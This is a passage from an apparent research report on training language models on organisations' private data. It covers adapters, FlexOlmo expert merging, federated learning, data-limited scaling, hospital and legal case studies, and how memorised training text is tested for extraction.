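Bhatt and colleagues propose checking the permissions of everyone involved, including the recipients, before the model receives a document. If Bob may not read it, the assistant must leave it out or ask Alice for her explicit consent. Copilot Tuning chooses its training files on the same principle. The check works even if a document contains misleading instructions, because the model never receives the material that Bob may not see. But it makes the assistant less useful for writing to outsiders, who may be allowed to read almost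 nothing. It also depends on correct access lists, which Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge organisations do not always have.

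## The case for joining separately trained parts

Neither isolated training nor retrieval lets one organisation benefit from another's data. Ten hospitals that each see a few dozen cases of a rare disease could learn more from their combined records than each could from its own, but the law may forbid them to pool the records. Under a proposed third approach, each hospital would train part of a model on its own machines. The hospitals would then exchange and join the parts, and no patient record would leave its hospital.

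### One adapter per customer

The simplest separately trained part is an adapter. In the usual method, introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues in *LoRA* (2021), a layer computes with W + BA, where W is the original grid of weights and training changes only the thin grids B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, and the short side of each thin grid is r, the adapter has r(d + k) numbers. Full fine-tuning would change all d × k numbers in W. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues adapted, a grid W of 12,288 by 12,288 holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, its adapter needs 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 numbers, or one for every 1,536 in the original. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the model's grids, and the file for each customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A provider could therefore store the base model and 100 adapters in about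 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

Suppose a provider trains one adapter for a bank and another for the bank's competitor. The bank's adapter depends on the frozen W, the bank's documents, the training settings and random starting numbers, and none of these contains anything from the competitor. The competitor's text is therefore as safe from the bank as it would be with two fully separate models, unless the provider also trains W on customers' data or starts one customer's adapter from another's.

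For the same reason, the bank gains nothing from the competitor's data. The two share only the cost of the base model. To gain more, they would have to use their adapters together.

### Choosing and combining adapters

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained one adapter for each group of documents with the same access rule. In their example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. Software ranks the adapters by how well their training documents match the question, skips those the user isn't allowed to use, and adds the highest-ranked of the rest to the base model. The cardiologist's answer draws on patients' payments, and the finance officer's draws on the hospital's own spending.

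The researchers tested the method on 21 public websites, which stood in for access groups, and four open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters. They gave each model the first half of a web page and measured its perplexity on the second half. A perplexity of 4 means, roughly, that the model's predictions were as uncertain as a pick among four equally likely tokens. With Llama 2, perplexity was 2.4 with every adapter available and 15.2 without the one trained on the page's site. The researchers then deleted some pages and retrained only the adapter trained on them, and perplexity on those pages rose from 1.8 to 11.9. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less compute than retraining on the whole collection.

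When Fleshman and colleagues averaged the two best-matching adapters, Llama 2's perplexity rose from 2.4 to 19.5, which is worse than with the right adapter missing. For Gemma, Google's open-weight model, it rose from 3.1 to 588. The test favours single adapters, because only one adapter had seen each page, but averaging two adapters' weights clearly doesn't combine their knowledge. Mixing also requires all the adapters to start from the same random numbers, so separate companies would have to agree on these in advance.

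*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) combines the adapters' outputs instead of their parameters. It weights each output by how closely the question matches the documents used to train that adapter. On two datasets, this matched or beat other ways of mixing adapters. Separate adapters also spare a company from training a model for every combination of access rights, of which a firm with n permission zones has 2ⁿ, according to the project's code repository (huawei-csl's *AC-LoRA*). Ten confidential projects would require up to 1,024 separate models but only ten adapters. The system also gives users a hint when they lack access to the most relevant adapter, which is helpful but reveals that such documents exist.

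In both systems, the adapters had not learned to work together before they were combined. In FlexOlmo, a design from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, the parts learn to do this during training.

### How FlexOlmo works

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks per layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data, which the ten hospitals cannot do. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train them separately.

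The method starts with a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner downloads this model and duplicates its feed-forward networks, so that every layer has two identical experts. The owner trains one copy on its private data and freezes everything else, including the other copy and the attention parts. In the experiments, each owner's private training used 50 billion tokens.

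Each private expert is trained alongside the same frozen public expert and the same attention parts, so the private experts work together reasonably well even though they were never trained with one another. Without the shared public expert, they become too different to combine well. In a smaller test, before any joint tuning, versions trained with the public expert averaged between 44.4 and 46.7 points across a set of benchmarks, while a version trained without it averaged 38.8.

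The router holds one row of numbers for each expert. To make its row, the owner takes a sample S_i of its private documents (1,000 in the experiments), converts each document d into a vector with an embedding model E, and averages the vectors:

r_i = (1/|S_i|) Σ E(d), summed over the documents d in S_i

This average is only a starting point. The owner adjusts the row while training the expert, and the public expert's row stays frozen.

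Merging requires no further training. Whoever assembles the model puts the experts side by side and stacks their rows into one grid, W_r. For a token that the model represents as the vector x, the router computes r(x) = W_r x, which gives each expert a score. The score is high when x points in a similar direction to that expert's row. The output is

y = Σ softmax(r(x)_i) M_i(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

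where M_i is expert i, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights. If a model had only a public expert with a score of 1 and a news expert with a score of 2, the output would be 27% public and 73% news. The full FlexOlmo has eight experts and uses four for each token. It has 37 billion parameters in total, 20 billion of which are active at a time.

Each owner has compared its expert only with the public one, so the training never settles whether an article about a mathematician should go to the news expert or the maths expert. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues therefore lower each private expert's score by adding a negative number b_i. The router then prefers a private expert to the public one only if

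r_i · x + b_i > r_pub · x

This makes each expert more likely to handle only the text that suits it. The owners can also choose to tune the merged router on public documents that resemble their private ones. In the smaller test, this raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8.

Here, "only internal data" means only that each private expert trains on one owner's data. The expert still starts as a copy of a public expert and works inside a public model. The merged model combines contributions from several organisations' data, so it isn't a per-organisation model.

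### What the merged model can do

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues trained experts on seven sets of text: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. They compared the merged model with the public model, each expert alone, and Branch-Train-Merge, the best earlier merging method, which runs several complete models and combines their predictions.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths | Code | Average over all tests |
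|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 42.4 |
| Code expert alone | 29.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
| Maths expert alone | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 41.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 59.4 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 52.4 |

A model trained on narrow data can lose much of its general ability when used alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns about 25, the code expert scored 29.5, compared with the public model's 55.9. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same expert alongside the public one, as its makers intended, and the two together scored 53.8. The public expert makes up for most of the loss, so an owner could benefit from this design even without partners.

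The abstract of *FlexOlmo* gives an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but in the full test the average rose from 42.4 to 52.4, or 24%. About half of that gain comes from maths and code, where the public model scored close to zero. A firm that starts from a good current model, which can already do maths and write code, should expect a smaller gain. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues also added maths and code experts to a stronger model, trained on 4 trillion tokens. The merged model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo 2, which Ai2 had trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. But the merged model needed 2.5 times as much computing to run.

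The FlexOlmo paper also measured how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart, in a test with the public dataset and three of the others. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 but took about twice as much computing to train. With equal computing, and therefore half the data, that model averaged 46.3. Organisations that are free to pool their data and can afford the training would probably do better to pool it. For those that can't, the relevant comparison is with the public model, which averaged 36.9 in this test.

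The researchers built all of these data sets from text that was public, or had been until recently, to stand in for closed archives. The sets divide neatly by subject, which makes routing easier. Ten hospitals would bring ten collections of similar notes, whose router rows might be almost identical. The benchmark results give little idea of how well the router would choose among them.

The researchers also prepared some of the data with the MMLU benchmark in mind. They used MMLU questions to find suitable Reddit forums, then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts as academic questions in formats modelled on MMLU. Few hospitals would prepare their archives this way. The Reddit data probably doesn't explain much of the MMLU gain, though, because the score also rose in the smaller test, which didn't include it.

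### Withdrawing data by removing a part

When a data owner leaves FlexOlmo, whoever runs the model deletes that owner's expert and its row in the router, without retraining anything. The other experts and the attention layers were not trained on the owner's data, so no trace of it should remain there. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

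The optional router tuning complicates an owner's withdrawal because it adjusts all the rows together, using public documents chosen for their resemblance to each owner's private data. A departing owner has therefore slightly influenced everybody's rows. For a strict withdrawal, the operator would have to go back to the untuned rows or repeat the tuning without that owner. Going back would lower the average score only slightly, since the full model averaged 51.3 without the tuning and 52.4 with it.

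A hospital that wants to delete only one patient's records must retrain its expert, just as it would have to retrain an isolated model, but no other hospital has to do anything. Smaller parts take less computation to retrain, which is an advantage of AdapterSwap's many small adapters.

Withdrawing one owner's data cleanly becomes harder when developers go beyond next-token training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) applied the FlexOlmo idea to post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Their paper, *Train separately, merge together*, reports that freezing all the shared parts at these stages made the experts much worse. The researchers therefore let each expert's training change the shared parts during reinforcement learning, and averaged the different versions when they merged the experts. Each owner's data then affects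 parameters that everyone uses, so deleting one expert would leave some of that influence behind unless the operator also redid the averaging without that expert's version and retrained the router.

An organisation that holds all the data can instead train one model as a whole and still be able to switch off parts of its knowledge. AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method that steers certain kinds of knowledge into modules, which an operator can switch off. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module made the model behave roughly like one trained without the corresponding data. Removal is therefore less exact than in FlexOlmo, but nobody has to train a module in isolation.

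### How federated learning differs

Federated learning is an older way to train on data that its owners keep at home. Each participant downloads the current model, trains it briefly on its own data and sends back the change Δ_i in the parameters. A server averages the changes from all n participants,

θ ← θ + (1/n) Σ Δ_i

and sends out the new model for another round. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) describes FlexOlmo as related to the "cross-silo" form, in which the participants are typically institutions and not, say, millions of phones.

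Federated learning, by contrast, produces one set of parameters for everybody. Fleshman and colleagues point out that it therefore offers no way to delete one participant's contribution or restrict who may use it. Even individual updates can be hard to separate by task. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) starts with updates that mix several tasks and needs labelled public data to recover a separate expert for each. Participants must also coordinate their training, whereas a FlexOlmo owner can train its expert at any time and contribute it a year after the others. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues add that federated learning has seen little use for language models because of the overhead of this coordination and the loss of performance, and that attackers can exploit the updates participants send.

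An advantage of federated learning is that the model stays the same size however many organisations join. In FlexOlmo, each expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters, so a version with 100 owners would have around 440 billion.

### From experiments to real data

Pirchert and colleagues shrank the experts by subtracting the public expert's parameters from each private expert's, keeping only the most important components of the difference, and storing these as the product of two small matrices. This turns a full expert into a LoRA adapter on top of the public expert. The rank can differ for each expert, and reasoning tasks needed a higher rank than factual ones. Their best merged model had 10.75 billion parameters and averaged 47.18, while the version with full-size experts had 33.27 billion and averaged 45.46. When they tested each expert beside the public expert, only the maths expert did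 worse after compression. Full-size experts seem to have had far more capacity than most of these subjects required.

The work belongs to Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open models for Danish. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) explains that the hospitals, universities and public bodies that would benefit most from such models often hold data they cannot share. The project wants users to be able to download the languages and subjects they need and run the combination on their own hardware. This is the most concrete plan for using FlexOlmo's design, but Pirchert and colleagues made their adapters from six experts Ai2 had already released, so they did not test the plan on any Danish hospital's records. In July 2025 Ai2 had publicly invited organisations with sensitive data to take part, but the outside project it described a year later was still at the research stage.

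Routing may also need more work before real owners can rely on it. *DistMoE* (2026) argues that FlexOlmo's method scores different owners' experts on different scales, because nobody trains the public expert's row on public data. A high score for one hospital's expert might then mean no more than a middling score for another's. FlexOlmo's negative bias and optional tuning address part of this problem.

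### What the other participants receive

A hospital that trains a model in isolation can keep its parameters private, but to join a merged model it must hand over an expert with billions of parameters trained on its patients' notes. If the group publishes the merged model, as Ai2 did with FlexOlmo, anyone can download that expert, run it on its own and query it without limit. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues recovered a small share of the training documents in their own attack. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model.

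The router row can also reveal information about an owner's data. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo builds the row from the average vector of the owner's private documents. A competitor could compare this average with the vectors of various topics and perhaps infer that a drug company's files focus on a particular disease. *MetaMoE* proposes blending in vectors from similar public documents, so that an outsider who doesn't know the number of private documents cannot recover their average. *MetaMoE* treats the FlexOlmo row as the exact average, but owners adjust the row in training before they share it, which should make the average harder to recover.

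The ten hospitals could instead choose one trusted host to run the merged model, and everyone else could only send it questions. The host would still hold all ten experts, though not the notes, and each hospital would depend on it for security. In return, a hospital that left could have its expert deleted from the only place it was stored. An owner whose expert is already public can ask for its removal from the official version, but not from copies others have downloaded.

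## How much capability is lost when training data is confined to one organisation

The ten hospitals would have little reason to combine their models if each one's own records were enough. Whether those records are enough depends largely on whether the hospital also trains on public text. Excluding public text reduces capability far more than excluding other organisations' private records, and a rough word count shows why.

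### How much text one organisation has

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff who each write 2,000 words a day, 220 days a year, for ten years. They produce

10,000 × 2,000 × 220 × 10 = 44 billion words

which is about 59 billion tokens. A large institution can plausibly reach this amount. Jiang and colleagues collected 59.9 billion words of notes that staff at NYU Langone had written over two decades. A law firm of forty people with the same habits would have only about 235 million tokens. The usable amounts are smaller, because emails quote earlier emails and contracts repeat standard clauses, and engineers usually remove such duplicates before training.

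In 2022, researchers at DeepMind estimated that a fixed amount of computing produces the best model when there are roughly 20 training tokens for every parameter. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with 530 billion parameters, which would need 11 trillion tokens. By this rule, the company's 59 billion tokens are enough for a model of about 3 billion parameters. The law firm's tokens are enough for a model of 12 million parameters, a ninth the size of NYUTron.

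Developers now often use far more text than the rule suggests, because the extra training improves a small model without raising the cost of running it. Meta trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 9 trillion tokens, or 9,000 per parameter. That is about 150 times the company's whole archive, for a model a third of the size.

The company lacks text, though it could easily pay to train on everything it has. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. NYU Langone spent roughly $180,000 to train its 1-billion-parameter Lang1 on about 315 billion tokens. At the same rate, one pass over 59 billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model would cost about $100,000.

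### What repetition can add

An organisation can get more from its text by training on it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by training more than 400 models. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its final error on unseen text was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

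They summed up their results in a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. For the company's 59 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes over the archive | Tokens the model reads | Worth in fresh tokens |
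|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 billion | 59 billion |
| 4 | 236 billion | 219 billion |
| 16 | 944 billion | 618 billion |
| 40 | 2,360 billion | 878 billion |
| No limit | No limit | 944 billion |

Training on the archive four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text, but after about sixteen passes the company gains little from more repetition. Even with unlimited repetition, its archive would be equivalent to about a tenth of Llama 3.2's training data.

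Later research is less optimistic, because the 2023 formula assumes that another pass never does harm. In practice, a model that sees the same documents too often starts to learn their accidental details and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe this with an extra error term. In its simplest form it is

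P · R · N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. Doubling the size of the model doubles the damage from each extra pass, and so does halving the amount of unique text.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested whether their formula leads to better decisions, using 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing. The 2022 rule, which treats repeated text as new, gave a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes over the data. Their formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted unseen text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 20.4 for the smaller one.

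Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes

where D is the total number of tokens the model reads, including repeats. That is around five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. Too many passes can be worse than none. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher error than a single pass over the same text.

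A fixed archive therefore also limits how large a model is worth training. With 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reach their lowest error at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes through the data. Scaling this up in proportion would give the company a limit of around 17 billion parameters, well above the 3 billion that suit a single pass. But Chai and Xiong worked out the limit only for archives of up to 1.5 billion tokens, so 17 billion is a rough guess and probably too high.

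Better training methods get somewhat more from the same text. The most useful seems to be much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one detail. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay reduced the overfitting term by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that 30 times the usual strength worked best, and that training several models separately and combining their predictions gave a further gain. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained models to predict the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden. They estimate that this helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

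None of these methods can supply knowledge that the archive doesn't contain. A model trained only on a furniture maker's emails would learn little chemistry, however many times the training repeated them.

### Public text also helps with internal subjects

Leaving out public text can make a model worse at the organisation's own subject, as well as at unrelated ones, because the model overfits sooner. This matters even to a furniture company that might accept a model with no knowledge of chemistry if it were excellent on furniture.

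DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data and worked with Thomson Reuters on Thomson, tested this on chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs. Its paper *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes two ways to use 300 million tokens of specialist text. In the usual method, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on the specialist text. In the other, they also mixed the specialist text into the general training, as 0.1% to 5% of the tokens. At 5%, each specialist document appeared about 33 times before fine-tuning began.

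The mixed method had lower error on unseen specialist text in all three subjects, but only by 0.8–2.0%. It raised scores on a mathematics test by up to 6 percentage points. On mathematical proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model did better than a 3-billion-parameter model that had seen proofs only in fine-tuning.

During fine-tuning on specialist text alone, the models' error on unseen text began to rise after about five passes. They tolerated many more passes in the mixed stage, because the general text kept pushing the parameters towards broader patterns. A company that excludes public text from training loses this protection against overfitting.

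DatologyAI has a commercial interest in early data mixing. Most firms can't use its method as described because they start from a finished model and would have to train a new one from the beginning. DatologyAI itself estimates that the extra cost pays off only after the model has processed about 1 trillion tokens in use. Starting from an early, partly trained version, as AWS's Nova Forge allows, might provide some of the benefit at lower cost.

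The best number of times to repeat the private text in such a mixture depends on its subject. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, mixed web text with one specialist subject at a time and repeated the specialist text up to seven times. Mathematics did best at around five repetitions, and medicine, code and Wikipedia at fewer. Subjects that were easier for the models to predict could generally be repeated more times before results got worse.

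Chai and Xiong found the reverse when they trained on one source at a time: results worsened faster with more predictable text. The disagreement matters for organisations whose archives are full of forms and standard clauses. Li and colleagues suggest first testing different repetition counts on a small model that has the same number of training tokens per parameter as the final one. In their experiments, a count that was safe for the small model was also safe for larger ones.

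### Hospital models trained on notes alone

NYUTron is the strictest real case, since its makers used no outside text. They fine-tuned it to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days, whether the patient would die in hospital, how long the stay would last, how many other chronic illnesses the patient had, and whether the insurer would refuse the claim.

NYUTron was scored by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. NYUTron scored between 78.7% and 94.9% on the five tasks, 5 to 15 points above older statistical models. So a hospital can build a useful predictor from its own notes alone. But NYUTron only fills in blanks and sorts notes into categories, so it can't draft a letter or answer a doctor's question.

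A model of this kind can also work unevenly inside a single organisation. ClinicLLM, another model trained on one health system's notes, predicted readmissions less well at hospitals with few examples, and for older patients and those with several illnesses. Fine-tuning it separately for each hospital helped most, raising AUC by 0.25% to 11.74%, with the largest gains where data was scarce. An organisation can therefore have plenty of data overall while some departments have too little.

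Hospital records also go out of date, so a hospital that trains its own model has to keep retraining it. Jiang and colleagues tested NYUTron and Lang1 on readmissions from three periods, and both models did worse on notes written longer after their training data ended.

### Lang1 and the value of mixing in web text

Half of Lang1's training text came from the web. Its developers then fine-tuned the model on labelled notes, using 362,259 to predict readmission and 41,842 to predict insurance denials, and tested it on notes from 2024. The table gives AUC for the 1-billion-parameter version and for a general model of about the same size.

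| Prediction | Lang1 before fine-tuning | Lang1 after fine-tuning | Llama 3.2 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 30 days | 48% | 77% | 72% |
| Death in hospital | 56% | 96% | 95% |
| Length of stay | 55% | 77% | 73% |
| Other chronic illnesses | 54% | 90% | 88% |
| Insurer refuses the claim | 43% | 87% | 85% |

The low scores before fine-tuning show that most of the performance came from labelled outcomes. For readmission, a model trained only on the labelled notes, without the initial training, scored just 7 points below the full version. The initial training helped more when Jiang and colleagues had few labelled notes.

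According to the abstract, Lang1 outperforms fine-tuned general models, including one with 70 billion parameters, by 3.64 to 6.75 points. Judging by the task-by-task figures, its lead over Llama 3.2 is smaller, at 1 to 5 points. A hospital that can't afford to train a model from scratch could fine-tune a downloaded one and get most of the benefit.

Lang1's lead over general models that had not been fine-tuned varied much more. It was 1.66 points for predicting deaths in hospital, where the best general model scored 94.2%, and 23.66 points for predicting insurance refusals. The admission note shows how sick a patient is, and any model trained on medical textbooks can recognise this. Whether an insurer will refuse a claim probably depends on local billing habits and the insurer's rules, which are much rarer in public text.

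The comparison somewhat favoured Lang1. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model with a small LoRA adapter but trained all of Lang1's parameters. In fine-tuning, they also cut every note to 512 tokens, although the average discharge note ran to about 1,000 words, so the larger models could not use their ability to read long documents. GPT-4o didn't output its probabilities, so they estimated them by asking it each question ten times and counting the answers. They did not test whether the stronger general models released since then would close the gap.

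Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of Lang1 on hospital notes alone. These predicted readmission, length of stay and insurance refusals about as well as the versions also trained on web text. The researchers concluded that web text "does not hurt much" and kept it for the general abilities it brings. This is the best direct evidence that training only on an organisation's own data does little harm to prediction. However, they did not try different proportions of web text, and they did not test writing or answering open questions, the uses for which most organisations want a language model.

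Jiang and colleagues took a version of Lang1 trained to predict readmission in New York patients and tested it on records from Beth Israel hospital in Boston. It scored 66.4%, compared with 77% on New York patients. But a version fine-tuned on the Boston records scored only 67.7%, so most of the drop came from the Boston records being harder to predict from, or fewer in number.

Llama 3.2 did better in Boston when fine-tuned on New York's records (60.8%) than when fine-tuned on Boston's own (58.3%). Boston had about 53,000 labelled notes in all, while New York had more than 360,000 for training. When Jiang and colleagues cut the New York set to the same size as Boston's, the advantage disappeared. A smaller hospital that trains only on its own notes can therefore end up with a worse model than it would get from seven times as many notes collected elsewhere.

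### Thomson and the cost of specialising a strong model

Thomson Reuters avoided most of the data shortage by building its model on Qwen3.5. The company's head of research said it trained the model "exclusively" on its own content, according to LawNext, a legal technology site. The technical report by Chen and colleagues contradicts this, listing general material in the training mixture as well. The company says it used none of its customers' data.

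When a firm starts from a strong general model, the main danger is that training on the firm's data erodes abilities the model already had. Kardos-Nyheim cites research that found models lose the ability to follow instructions before they lose knowledge of the world. A lawyer would notice this quickly, because a model that gets the case law right but doesn't use the requested format creates extra work.

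Chen and colleagues first tried to limit the loss of general ability by using smaller training steps, shorter runs and LoRA adapters. Each method preserved more of that ability, but the model learned correspondingly less about law. After the later training stages, none of these versions did better in general ability or law than a model that had skipped training on the company's documents.

They had more success with hard training followed by merging. They averaged the parameters from before and after the continued pre-training:

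θ_merged = (1 − w) · θ_before + w · θ_after

A lower w keeps more of the original model. The researchers tried values of w from 0.1 to 1 and training runs of 20 to 200 billion tokens. Long runs at a high learning rate, merged with a low w, gave the best balance. After further training, the merged model beat the model that had not been trained on the documents, on both legal and general tests. The company's archive therefore helped, but only after a repair step that many firms would not know to take.

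Chen and colleagues' results include an intermediate model, Snowdon. Researchers at Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London had retrained Qwen to give more politically balanced answers, before the continued pre-training on the company's archive. Comparing all three models shows which stage caused which change:

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
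| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

Thomson Reuters ran these tests itself and wrote many of the legal ones. The overall gain of 5.5 points also overstates what the archive contributed. Just over half of that gain comes from two of the 24 tests, political neutrality and long documents, and Snowdon had already made most of the improvement on those two. Without them, Thomson's average lead over Qwen is about 2.9 points.

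Chen and colleagues call coding the only area with mild forgetting, but factuality also ended below Qwen's score. Both had fallen by the Snowdon stage. Later training recovered part of the loss in factuality but made coding slightly worse. On a test of completing tasks in a computer terminal, the score fell from 54.0 with Qwen to 48.3 with Thomson. On a test of fixing real software faults, it barely changed. Thomson Reuters did not aim to improve coding, and a firm that needs its model to program should expect to take deliberate steps to protect that ability.

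Access to the company's databases explains much of Thomson's advantage over rival products. Kardos-Nyheim reports that when Thomson researched legal questions in Westlaw and Practical Law, its citations supported 83% of its claims. Leading general models that searched the open web scored 65% and 68%. But when Chen and colleagues gave unmodified Qwen the same research tools as Thomson, it scored 85%. Thomson's reports were more complete, at 87% against 82% for Qwen's. LawNext reports that when every model had only web content, Thomson was competitive but did not lead. For legal research that can be checked, access to the right documents seems to matter more than training a model on them.

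The final training run cost under $450,000, about 1% of the $40 million total. Chen and colleagues say most of the money went on research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. It also paid for experts, and Kardos-Nyheim describes senior lawyers working full-time for months on marking schemes for difficult research questions.

So far, the company has used less than 10% of its archive in continued pre-training. Lorica reported that Thomson handles only 5–10% of CoCounsel's model use. According to LawNext, Thomson began as the default for one feature, which reviews large sets of documents and puts the results in a table.

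### Whether general models catch up

BloombergGPT is the example usually given to warn against building a specialist model. Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced the 50-billion-parameter model in 2023, having trained it from scratch on roughly equal parts of its own financial archive and public text. It beat other open models of similar size on financial tests. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on most of the tests they compared. On numerical questions about company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT got 43%. BloombergGPT was still better at picking out the names of people and companies in financial documents.

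In late 2025, a team that shared several members with Lang1's compared two AI assistants built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models scored higher on 1,000 questions from public medical benchmarks. This is evidence against assuming that a product is better because it is labelled medical, but it is weaker evidence about the value of private training data. The questions tested published medicine, which is well covered in general models' training data. General models can't learn from public sources which patients a particular hospital will readmit.

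General models seem to catch up fastest where the specialist's advantage is public knowledge or general reasoning. BloombergGPT's archive may have been valuable, but questions about company reports also require arithmetic, and a larger general model was better at that. The advantage from private records lasts longer when they contain the answer and nobody else has them. C3 AI's programming language is an example, but even there, general models solved most of the tasks once they had tools to look things up.

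Thomson Reuters plans for general models to keep improving. Chen and colleagues describe Qwen3.5 as roughly level with the best models of November 2025, and say their training made it better than some models released up to seven months later. Such a lead doesn't last long, and LawNext reports that the company has changed its base model about half a dozen times during the project and now treats the training process as the asset. This makes sense for a publisher with a large research team, but a hospital or law firm that trains a model once and keeps it for three years will probably fall behind a general model with access to the same documents.

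### Where confinement costs least and most

A model trained only on one organisation's data loses the least capability on predictions with a fixed set of answers and a long record of past outcomes, such as readmissions or insurance refusals. A large hospital can predict these well with a small model and no outside text. Tens of thousands of labelled cases are more useful for this than billions of words, and the hospital can often get the labels from its billing and admissions systems.

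A strict ban on public text harms answers about internal facts more than excluding other organisations' private data does. The answer may be in the organisation's archive, but the model also has to understand the question and explain the answer clearly, and it learns those skills mainly from general text. A firm can avoid most of this loss by starting from a public base model. It then gives up only what other organisations' private data would have added. That may be little for a company with 10,000 staff, but a small hospital or a forty-person law firm could gain a lot from its peers' records.

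Strict confinement reduces capability most in programming, open-ended research and complex reasoning. These draw on many kinds of knowledge, and the largest archive discussed here, NYU Langone's 80 billion tokens, is under 1% of what Meta used to train a very small general model. Narrow training can damage these abilities even in a model that already has them, as it did with FlexOlmo's code expert. An organisation that needs this kind of work has to use a model trained on public text, either as the base for its own model or as a separate general model for those tasks.

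## What can be recovered from a model trained on internal data

Organisations accept these losses partly to keep their documents private. That privacy depends on how much of the documents someone can recover from the model's parameters. Researchers have studied this mainly on public text, using tests that an organisation can also run on its own model.

### Recovering text from a known beginning

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce passages of its training text word for word. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found in 2023 that this is more likely when the model is larger, the text is repeated in the training data, or the prompt is longer.

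In the usual test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with exactly the next 50. In the simplest version, the model always picks its most likely next token, so each passage gets one attempt and either passes or fails.

Models in everyday use choose at random among the likelier tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Testers can allow for this by computing the probability p of the exact continuation. They multiply the probability of each token, given all the tokens before it:

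p = p_θ(x_{a+1} | x_1, …, x_a) × … × p_θ(x_{a+j} | x_1, …, x_{a+j−1})

Here a is the length of the prefix and j the length of the continuation. Text that the model hasn't memorised nearly always has a tiny p. Even if the model gave each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. They checked this threshold on books published after the models' training had ended, and p for the distinctive text in those books was always far below it. Someone who sends the same prefix n times gets the exact continuation at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, that is 63% after 1,000 attempts.

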